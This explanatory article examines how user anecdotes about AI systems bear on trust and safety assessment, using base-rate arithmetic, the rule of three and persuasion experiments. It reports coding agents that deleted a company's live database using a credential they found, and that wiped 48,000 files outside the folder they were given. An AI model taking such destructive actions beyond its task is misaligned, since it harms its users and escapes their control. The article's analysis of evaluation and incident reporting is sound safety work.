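# User anecdotes about AI systems: their effect on trust and on safety assessment

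## What anecdotes, trust and safety assessment mean here

User anecdotes about AI systems are accounts of particular experiences with chatbots, coding agents, self-driving cars and similar products, told by the people who had them or passed on by others. They spread through social media, news reports, medical case reports and companies' own publicity. They matter to AI safety because people decide how far to trust a system partly on what they hear about it, and safety evaluators sometimes learn of a fault from a user before they find it themselves. Anecdotes can mislead or correct both groups, so the practical problem is to work out how strong a conclusion a given story supports.

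Two stories from early 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Bethany Crystal, a New Yorker who runs a consulting business, woke from a nap with red spots on her legs and described them to ChatGPT. In Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'* (2026), she recalls the chatbot telling her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower the platelet count and increase bleeding. She says that without the chatbot's insistence she might not have reached the emergency room in time.

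The alarming story comes from Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. On 25 April he posted on X that an AI coding agent had deleted his company's live database in about nine seconds. As Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), the agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the software kept for trials) when a login credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data, and that volume held the live database.

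If Crystal's account is accurate, ChatGPT can respond to a serious symptom with the right urgency. The account doesn't show how often ChatGPT does so, or how many people with harmless spots it sends to hospital. The next user will also describe different symptoms in different words, and wording can matter a good deal. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a case in which two users worded the same life-threatening emergency slightly differently, and one got advice to go to the emergency room while the other got advice to take aspirin and stay home.

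Crane's story supports a similarly limited conclusion, that a coding agent with access to a powerful credential may use it destructively without being told to. Someone whose own agent has such access should probably take notice, but people who use a chatbot to draft letters learn almost nothing about that use. Crane himself drew a fairly narrow lesson, telling ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would go on using it every day.

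### Anecdotes, testimonials and statistics

An *anecdote* is an account of one or a few particular experiences with an AI system, told by the user or passed on by others. A *testimonial* is a first-person anecdote that recommends the system or warns against it. Crystal and Crane both gave testimonials. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* recounts an anecdote that is not a testimonial. After consulting ChatGPT about cutting down on salt, a 60-year-old man replaced it with sodium bromide. Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors wrote the case up for a medical journal. Their training makes the diagnosis more believable, but the report still covers only one man.

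Companies also publish testimonials, which they select themselves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026) is about a journalist who entered months of symptoms into the chatbot, followed its advice to see a doctor and turned out to have congestive heart failure. It ends with his words "ChatGPT saved my life."

*Statistical evidence* is a figure computed over many cases, such as an error rate or a crash rate per mile. Computing a rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which a failure could have occurred, called the *exposure*. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT every week for wellness advice, which gives an exposure but no outcomes. Crystal's story reports one outcome, but combining it with OpenAI's figure does not produce a rate. Collecting a hundred more stories like hers would not produce one either,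 as long as nobody knows how many conversations they came from.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trusting" a system can mean believing in it or using it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still build on, separates the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or handing it the job. The review connects them through a chain taken from social psychology, in which information and experience form beliefs, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time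 to set it up. People may also rely on a system without trusting it, as when a programmer close to a deadline runs code she does not trust.

A story about an AI system enters this chain at the beginning, as information. Lee and See write that reputation and gossip let people develop trust without any direct contact. But a story can change a person's attitude without changing their behaviour, or the reverse, so measuring one does not measure the other. Biswas and Lin (2026) face this problem in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which uses records of chatbot conversations. They label a user who carries on after an answer as "accepting" it, but caution that the records document what people write next, while private beliefs and later decisions remain largely unobserved.

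*Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliably it does the task at hand. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and *undertrust* is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See call the latter distrust, a more loaded word.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of every 100 questions about drug interactions correctly, and a user expects 95 correct answers. She overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. If she acts on a hundred answers without checking them, she will act on 20 wrong ones while expecting 5. Suppose also that a coding agent repairs 90 of every 100 small bugs correctly, and a programmer expects it to repair 50. He undertrusts it by 40 percentage points. If he therefore does all hundred repairs by hand, he spends time on 90 that the agent would have got right.

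Expressing trust as a percentage is a simplification, and even well-calibrated trust does not determine how much to rely on a system, because that also depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A person who knows that an agent succeeds 99 times in 100 may reasonably let it rename holiday photographs but not give it access to the only copy of a database.

Lee and See describe two further properties of trust that are relevant to anecdotes. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system about equally whether it is right 60 or 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and a particular time. A reader of Crane's post who stops asking chatbots about medicine has applied a fact about one function to another. Someone who uses a story about last year's model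 to decide how much to trust this year's does something similar.

They also sort the information that trust is based on into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most anecdotes describe performance on a single occasion. Process information is easier to apply elsewhere. For example, a reader who knows that the agent found a powerful credential stored on Crane's computer can check their own computer for one.

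Lee and See argue that people feel trust as well as reason about it, and that the feeling influences the reasoning more than the other way around. If that is right, a vivid story may affect trust more than a table of error rates does. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and by how much.

### What goes into a safety assessment

A *safety assessment* is a judgment of how often and how badly a system fails, made to guide decisions about its release, use or regulation. It draws on tests before release, monitoring during use, and outside reports.

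In tests before release, often called evaluations or "evals", a developer or an independent evaluator gives the system a set of tasks and counts the failures. The evaluator knows the number of trials, so the result is a failure rate, but only for those tasks. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab mentions that Railway continuously tests its AI assistant against cases modelled on real use. The agent that deleted Crane's database was a different company's product, and it reached Railway through an older command that bypassed the protections built into the rest of the service. The assistant's test results therefore did not measure the risk of a deletion by that route.

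Monitoring in use means watching what the system does with real customers, through logs, automatic detectors or samples of conversations. The developer can usually count the uses, but failures are harder to count because a person or a detector has to recognise them first. Railway could easily have overlooked the PocketOS deletion because, as Abdelwahab explains, the agent presented a valid credential and Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for a customer's routine script.

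Outside reports come from users, doctors, journalists and *incident databases*, which are public collections of reported AI harms, usually drawn from news stories. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps one. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated two days after Crane's post. An evaluator generally knows neither the exposure nor the true number of failures behind such reports, but they cover situations that no tester thought of.

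### Where an anecdote can go wrong

Between an event and a reader's opinion of an AI system there are three places for error to enter.

**Misperception.** The user may be mistaken about what happened. Crane wrote that the deletion had taken all the volume's backups with it, but Railway kept separate copies offsite. He had reason to think the backups were gone, because his first exchanges with Railway indicated that nothing was recoverable, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* notes. Abdelwahab explains that the old command had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored them 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. PocketOS and its customers had about 30 hours of chaos, which is serious, but they did not suffer the permanent loss that the first post described. The OECD's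 entry nonetheless lists "significant data loss".

People can also be wrong about causes. Aten credits ChatGPT with saving his life, but his wife, who is a nurse, had already urged him to take his symptoms seriously, and nobody can know what he would have done on her advice alone. Crane quoted the agent's explanation of the deletion, in which it "confessed" to guessing. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. In the bromide case, the doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told their patient, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. Some people also make up their stories. BGR's *The Fake Story Of How ChatGPT Saved Someone's Life* describes a Reddit user who claimed a chatbot had caught a heart problem and later admitted that the story was fake.

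**Selective reporting.** People report only some of their experiences with AI systems. The *reporting probability* of a failure is the chance that it becomes a report others can see. Successes have their own reporting probability. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* spread the story further. He had given the agent eleven repair jobs. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reports in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) that the first ten went through without trouble, but these successes were mentioned only as background to the eleventh job.

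In medicine, the selection may well run in the opposite direction. In *chatgpt sent me to the er*, Orenstein describes how a chatbot's list of warning signs made him look in the mirror and notice that one pupil was smaller than the other, a sign of a torn artery in the neck. People are more likely to tell a story like this than one about a chatbot sending them to hospital for nothing, and a person it wrongly reassures may never connect the later illness with the conversation. *Selection effects* are distortions like these, which arise because the cases we see are not a random sample of all cases.

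Readers can give an accurate report too much or too little weight. By 30 April, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. A reader who saw it on X, on ABC News and in the OECD's database had read about the same event three times. Other users have reported similar deletions, including one of a law professor's syllabus and lecture notes, which Tom's Hardware covers in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A handful of such reports could come from a rare fault in a heavily used kind of product or from a common fault that few people report.

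It is just as possible to give an anecdote too little weight. Many Reddit users responded to the story of the 48,000 deleted files by criticising the developer for keeping no remote backups, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Backups would have limited the damage, but their absence does not explain why the agent deleted files outside the folder it was supposed to clean.

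It helps to distinguish these errors because fixing one doesn't fix the others. A complete log of that eleventh job would remove any doubt about what the agent did, but it would contain nothing about how many other developers ran similar jobs safely. Even a perfectly representative set of reports could alarm or reassure a reader far more than the evidence warrants.

### When the anecdote is right and the test is wrong

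Tests also have errors. Their tasks may omit the situation that causes a failure, or their scoring may pass an answer that would harm someone who followed it. An anecdote from real use can reveal failures that tests miss in these ways, and a single accurate report is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen.

Crane's post was wrong about what had happened to his data, but right that there was no safeguard to stop the agent from deleting it. Customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the command the agent used took effect immediately. Within days of the post, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to that command and also delayed the deletion of backups. Cooper said that other improvements under discussion with Crane were already in development before the incident, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how far the post revealed new problems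 and how far it only sped up planned fixes.

The account of the 48,000 files is more useful to a tester because it includes a mechanism. The folder the agent was cleaning contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere, and the agent followed them to the developer's real work. A tester who doubts the story can build a similar folder and run the agent on it.

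## What a story can show about a failure rate

The number of failure stories that reach the public depends on how much people use a system, how often it fails, and how often somebody makes a failure public. Multiplying the three gives the number to expect:

visible reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents mixes these three factors. They separate the factors with methods from epidemiology, because epidemiologists also have to study populations of uncertain size through incomplete reports.

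Two invented assistants show how badly a count of stories can mislead.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 100 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Failures that happen | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 1% |
| Public stories | 20 | 5 |

Assistant A has four times as many failure stories as assistant B, but a conversation with A is only a fifth as likely to go wrong. A has more stories because it has ten times as many conversations and its users are twice as likely to report a failure. A reader who ranked the assistants by these 25 stories would get the order wrong, even if every story were true and carefully told.

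Estimating a failure rate from stories requires dividing the number of stories by both the exposure and the probability that a failure gets reported. Companies sometimes publish the exposure, but the reporting probability is usually a guess. If people report 2% of A's failures, 20 stories imply a rate of 1 in 100,000. If they report 0.02%, the rate is 1 in 1,000, and if they report 20%, it is 1 in a million.

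Guessing the exposure wrong does just as much damage. In *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander supposes that he hears one horrible story of police brutality a week and that fifty more get no coverage for each one he hears. That makes about 2,650 cases a year, or one for every 38 police officers if the United States has 100,000 of them. Alexander then tells his readers that the real number of officers is 500,000, or perhaps five million, and asks whether their opinion has changed. With five million officers, there is one case for roughly every 1,900. He doesn't give the true number and tells readers to look it up, which they should have done before deciding how bad the problem was.

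Stories can still set a minimum failure rate. If 20 separate stories about A are genuine, at least 20 failures happened, so the failure rate is at least 1 in 5 million, whatever the reporting probability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses similar reasoning for side effects that doctors and patients report. Its 2005 guidance for drug companies, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, recommends dividing the number of reports by the estimated number of patients and comparing the result with how often the same condition occurs in the general population. Since many cases go unreported, a reporting rate above that background level can be a strong sign of a problem. A lower rate isn't reassuring, because missing reports could explain it.

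The floor holds only for genuine stories. The FDA warns visitors to its public database that nobody has verified the reports, that many are duplicates, and that a report does not establish that the drug caused the event. False stories matter most when the real failure is very rare. Suppose A has a fault once in a billion conversations, and one conversation in 10 million leads somebody to report that fault by mistake or make it up. A hundred million conversations would produce about ten false stories and, almost certainly, no true ones.

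### Why one story barely changes the odds

Suppose a reader thinks A is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 conversations or once in 100,000. She then comes across a true story of a failure. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her existing odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of coming across the story if the higher rate is correct, divided by the probability of coming across it if the lower rate is correct.

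At the higher rate, 100 million conversations contain 10,000 failures, and if 2% are reported, she should expect 200 public stories. At the lower rate she should expect 20. If failures occur independently, the chance of at least one story is 1 − e^(−200) at the higher rate and 1 − e^(−20), or about 0.999999998, at the lower. Because a story is almost certain at either rate, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and seeing one leaves her odds practically unchanged.

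Now suppose someone picks one of the 100 million conversations at random and it is a failure. The probability of this is 1 in 10,000 at the higher rate and 1 in 100,000 at the lower, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Her odds go from even to 10 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, a probability of about 91%. This conversation could match the one in the public story word for word and would still deserve more weight, only because she picked it at random.

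By the same arithmetic, a story about a little-used product can be stronger evidence than an identical story about a widely used one. For a specialist tool with 50,000 uses and the same 2% reporting probability, the expected number of stories is 0.1 at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.01 at 1 in 100,000. A story about that tool therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9.6, close to the 10 for a failure in a randomly drawn use. That ratio applies only if the reader had the tool in mind before hearing the story, because with thousands of small tools in use, a journalist can almost always find one with a story.

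Counting stories is more useful than noticing that one exists, because a reader can tell 200 stories from 20. But the reader can't use that difference without knowing what share of failures people report. The same 10,000 failures would produce 200 stories if people reported 2% of them and 20 if they reported 0.2%. Most readers also don't know the total number of stories, only how many they happened to see.

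A lack of stories is evidence only about failures that people would notice and talk about. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations and users report 2% of cases, the chance that A's 100 million conversations produce no story is about 2 in a billion, so a lack of stories would be good evidence that the rate is lower. If users seldom recognise the failure, as with false reassurance about an illness, a lack of stories would be unsurprising whether the rate was 1 in 100,000 or lower.

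Testers who find a single failure can better judge what it shows about the failure rate because they know how many trials they ran. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. One harmful output in that test favours a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 2,000, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54. But it favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of about seven, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts would be expected to fail about five times in the test. A user's story doesn't include the number of trials, so nobody can use it to make this comparison.

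### What a single story can establish

If a company claims that its agent can't delete a live database, one confirmed deletion refutes the claim, even if millions of other jobs went well. The same deletion does little to weaken a claim that deletions are rare. Much of the public argument over AI mishaps seems to arise because one side means that failures are rare and the other takes this to mean that they never happen.

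Kaur separates these two questions formally. When the question is whether a model can produce some harmful output at all, a reproduced example has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would report such an output from a model that cannot produce it. If the procedure gives a false alarm one time in 100, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. When the behaviour is rare, a test that finds no failure has a ratio close to 1, because a capable model would usually pass too.

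For a user's story, ε covers hoaxes, misunderstandings and failures that another program caused. It is large for an anonymous post and much smaller for a complete log that someone else has reproduced. Similarly, under the FDA's guidance on drug reports, even one well-documented case can justify an investigation, particularly if the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, or if the event is very rare among people who don't take it.

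Reproducing an AI failure can take many attempts, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found many queries that produce a given unwanted behaviour in fewer than 1% of attempts. If a user's query triggers a failure 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so she shouldn't conclude from 20 normal answers that the user made the failure up.

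A detailed story can also show how a failure unfolds, which may be more useful than knowing only that it happened. A tester can use the story of the 48,000 deleted files to rebuild the folder, run an agent on it a thousand times, and measure the failure rate in that situation. But the tester can't tell from the story how often that situation arises in ordinary use.

### Why users find failures that tests miss

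When the number of tests is known, a run with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe. If a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Failure rates above 3/n would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures can rule out those rates with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones.

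The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues addressed it to surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. They recommend it for series of more than 30 patients.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is still just about possible. By Kaur's calculation, passing all 520 AdvBench prompts rules out only rates above about 1 in 174, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing them all. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000, which was assistant A's actual rate, would take nearly 300,000 tests without a failure. Three thousand tests would have missed A's fault about 97% of the time, while its users ran into it 1,000 times and told 20 stories about it.

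Jones and colleagues note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, while a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. Users can therefore be the first to see a fault even when the developer has tested competently. Drug regulators accept this as normal. In its guidance, the FDA calls clinical trials impractical in almost all cases for detecting side effects rarer than about 1 in 2,000 to 3,000, and it relies on evidence gathered after a drug goes on sale.

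The rule of three also requires independent trials, which most tests don't have. Test writers often produce many paraphrases of the same few requests, and a model that handles one paraphrase will tend to handle the others. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the test contains only about 29% as much information as it would if all the prompts were independent. A test of 520 such prompts would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

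The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly deliberate, because the test prompts imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But finding no failures on one kind of input doesn't show how high the failure rate could be on another.

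Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by estimating how close each query comes to producing the bad behaviour, even when it doesn't, and extrapolating from the worst ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can go wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Users' stories are also hardest to replace for these inputs.

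The rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate, which should not be treated as the likely rate. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations, but the true number could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends using everything known about the risk, including evidence from outside the test. A similar problem arises in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three, rather than the rate of spontaneous reports, to assign a frequency to a side effect discovered only after approval. This can overstate how common the side effect is, but regulators evidently prefer that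 error to treating a count of reports as a frequency.

### Success stories

The same arithmetic applies to stories in which a chatbot saved somebody. With hundreds of millions of people asking about their health, some dramatic rescues will happen whether the chatbot is excellent or mediocre, and some of the people involved will talk about them. So one such story is little evidence of how good the chatbot is.

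Rescue stories also leave out the false alarms. Suppose a million people describe symptoms to a chatbot, and 1,000 of them have a real emergency. A careful chatbot sends 900 of those 1,000 to hospital, along with 1% of everyone else, or 9,990 people. A useless one sends everyone. If 5% of the people with emergencies who are sent to hospital go public, the careful chatbot gets 45 rescue stories and the useless one gets 50. None of those stories include the 999,000 people whom the useless chatbot sent to hospital unnecessarily.

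Even a success drawn at random is weaker evidence than a failure if the system is fairly reliable. Suppose a user wonders whether a chatbot answers 95% or 80% of her questions correctly. One correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, in favour of the better rate. One wrong answer has a ratio of 20/5, or 4, in favour of the worse one. About eight correct answers would cancel out one wrong answer. Her own experience isn't selected the way the stories she hears from others are, so ten correct answers in a row would be reasonable evidence for the better rate, with a combined ratio of about 5.6. This holds only if she checks the answers, and only for the kind of question she asks.

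### When a trend in stories is informative

A count of stories can't reveal a failure rate, but a rising count sometimes means that the rate is rising. The number of reports is the product of exposure, failure rate and reporting probability. If the reporting probability stays the same, it cancels out when two periods are compared, so it doesn't matter whether it was 2% or 0.02%. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than absolute counts, provided that the biases are stable and the method of counting doesn't change. To find the change in the failure rate, one still has to divide the growth in reports by the growth in exposure.

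*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) interprets a rise in recorded AI incidents as "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity" without adjusting for growth in use. It cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 count is 55% higher than the 2024 count, but over roughly the same period, businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300%, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If use grew about as fast and reporting habits stayed the same, incidents per use fell by more than half.

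Business spending is a crude proxy for exposure, especially for incidents that involve private individuals or older systems. Trout and colleagues built their own indices and also found usage growing substantially faster than incidents, but they describe the incident index as very noisy. The rise from 149 to 362 is not evidence that AI became more dangerous per use, though the figures don't establish that it became safer per use either, and the total amount of harm may well have grown. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the total for one serious kind of chatbot harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, which would mean that the rate fell.

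Reporting habits are harder to measure than exposure. In its guidance, the FDA lists publicity, lawsuits and a product's newness among the things that change how many reports come in, and asks companies to treat comparisons between reporting rates with "extreme caution". The disclaimer on its current database says the data alone cannot be used to "evaluate changes in event rates over time", as quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

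Suppose Assistant A's developer halves its failure rate in a year when use doubles, so the number of failures stays at 1,000. Then one story goes viral, other users learn that theirs are worth telling, and the probability that a failure is reported triples to 6%. The public sees 60 stories instead of 20 and concludes that A is getting worse, even though each conversation is half as likely to fail as before.

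Reporting delays can make the latest months look safer than they were, because databases often record an incident under the date of the report, which may come months after the event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for the delay and uses Google search data to help separate a real rise in risk from a burst of attention. Its denominator for self-driving cars is the number of miles driven, which California's motor vehicle department records, but for deepfakes it has only an estimate based on how many people have bookmarked the software.

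Sudden changes in the number of reports are easier to interpret than slow ones. If reports of deleted files triple in the two days after an update to a coding agent, the number of users has probably not tripled, and the update is an obvious possible cause. If the jump begins the morning after a famous programmer posts about deleted files, it is much weaker evidence that the failure rate rose.

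## Experiments on stories versus statistics

A single true story about a widely used chatbot is weak evidence of how often it fails, but people may still find it persuasive. Researchers have tested this for decades by giving some people an anecdote and others a statistic, then measuring how far each group accepts the same claim. Most of these experiments come from research on persuasion and medical decisions, so their stories are about topics like surgery and local politics, not AI.

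Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, don't support the common assumption that stories are always more persuasive than statistics. Early reviews gave some reason for the assumption. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) cites a 1994 count by Baesler and Burgoon of 19 experiments that compared the two directly. Anecdotes were more convincing in 13 of them and statistics in only 2, with no difference in the other 4. But a count ignores the size of each study and the size of each difference, while meta-analyses take account of both.

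### What the meta-analyses found

Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled 15 investigations and found statistics slightly more persuasive than anecdotes, with an average correlation of r = .10. If we picked one reader of the statistics and one reader of the anecdote at random, the reader of the statistics would be more persuaded about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

Whether statistics or stories have more influence may depend on what researchers measure. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* (2015), statistics influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more strongly, while narratives had more effect on what people intended to do. The paper's explanation is that beliefs and attitudes are mainly matters of thinking, whereas intentions depend more on feeling.

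Whether anecdotes or statistics are more persuasive may also depend on how much the subject worries people. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more influential when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or it affected the reader personally. Statistics were more influential when the threat was mild, the issue didn't concern health, or it affected somebody else.

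However, a 2023 meta-analysis of 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between narratives and statistics (r = 0.016), and no significant difference within either health or non-health topics. Narratives did have an advantage in health messages that urged people to take preventive steps. So a medical subject is probably not enough to make a story more persuasive than a statistic. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local. The result for intentions fits the 2015 finding reasonably well.

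Results vary a lot around all these averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, including whether to tell a story. The typical average difference was again about r = .10. They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall. These generally included both positive and negative values, so the kind of message that works better on average can easily work worse in a particular case. This was still a problem when they specified the conditions that were supposed to favour one kind of message, which is a reason for caution about Freling's conditions too.

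O'Keefe and Hoeken also treat beliefs, attitudes and intentions as interchangeable because O'Keefe had earlier found that messages affect them equally on average. If he is right, the apparent difference between effects on beliefs and effects on intentions may not be real.

### An experiment in which the statistic won

Anecdotes are usually more vivid than statistics, so an experiment that compares the two may be measuring the effect of vividness. Baesler and Burgoon tried to separate the two effects by writing vivid and dull versions of both, and found that statistics were then more persuasive. Hoeken tested the same idea with 324 participants, who each read one of three versions of an invented newspaper article. The article described a plan for a cultural centre in the Dutch town of Doetinchem and the mayor's expectation that the centre would make a profit within four years.

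The anecdotal version described a centre in Groningen that had made a profit within four years. Hoeken chose Groningen as a deliberately poor comparison because it is a much larger university city in another part of the country. The statistical version cited a study of 27 centres in towns of various sizes, which had on average made a profit within four years. The causal version gave reasons to expect visitors, such as a fire that had destroyed a popular cinema nearby. Participants rated how likely the profit seemed and then how good the argument was. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

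| | Anecdote | Statistic | Causal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 3.60 | 3.57 | 3.70 |
| Acceptance of the claim | 3.67 | 4.17 | 3.62 |
| Judged quality of the argument | 3.00 | 3.95 | 3.91 |

The statistic was half a point more persuasive than the anecdote, although readers found the two equally vivid. Readers judged the causal explanation about as good as the statistic, but it persuaded them no more than the anecdote did. People's opinions about which evidence is strong are therefore an unreliable guide to which evidence has changed their minds, which is a problem for any survey that asks users why they trust a product.

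Hoeken warns against drawing general conclusions from a single topic. The finances of a cultural centre are also a very unthreatening topic, so we would expect statistics to be more persuasive than stories here, based on Freling's results.

### When people ignore what they know about the sample

Hoeken's readers evidently noticed that one ill-matched example was weaker evidence than data from 27 centres. Participants in a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett were much less careful. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, the researchers gave people a story about a woman on welfare and told some that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and a third group nothing. This information made little difference. Even people told that she was atypical changed their opinion of welfare recipients in general about as much as those told that she was typical.

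Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, tested a story that added no information to the statistic, which rules out defending these readers on the grounds that even an unusual case is informative. They described a fictitious trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some participants then read about Jamie, a patient in that trial whose headaches had persisted. She had no side effects and was already included in the statistic as one of the 127 failures, so her story should not have changed anybody's estimate.

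Compared with people who saw only the statistic, people who read about Jamie thought the injections were less effective and were less willing to try them or give them to a child. Line and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, the second time with 1,539 participants, and again found that the story lowered belief in the treatment. Adding the story of a patient who had improved did not consistently cancel out this effect.

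A success story added nothing when people already had the trial's result. This also answers the objection that participants used Jamie's story merely because the researchers had put it in front of them, since they had the same reason to use the success story. But when people received a success story and no statistic, they became about as favourable to the treatment as people who had seen the result for all 1,000 patients. (The story mentioned that the patient was in a clinical trial, so readers may have guessed that others had improved too.)

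British researchers found a similar asymmetry when they showed more than 300 people statistics, personal anecdotes or both about unpopular government policies, such as a tax on meat. BR-UK's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* reports that neither favourable statistics nor favourable anecdotes changed people's judgments, but an anecdote against a policy lowered both belief in its effectiveness and support for it. The effect was weaker when a favourable statistic accompanied the negative anecdote.

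### Patient testimonials and pictures of the odds

Patients choosing a treatment often hear from several former patients, whose results may not reflect the treatment's success rate. *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions* (Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel, 2005) studied this with prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport. Participants imagined having angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and chose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure. They all saw the cure rates for both treatments, followed by accounts from imaginary patients. The proportion of success stories matched the cure rates for some participants but not for others.

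When the cure rates appeared in ordinary prose, 41% of people chose bypass surgery after reading representative stories, compared with 20% after reading unrepresentative ones, although the statistics were the same.

Fagerlin and her colleagues then gave other participants a pictograph, which shows a rate as a set of small icons, and a quiz about the cure rates. With both aids, 38% chose bypass after representative stories and 44% after unrepresentative ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second study tested the aids separately. The quiz had no effect, but the pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%.

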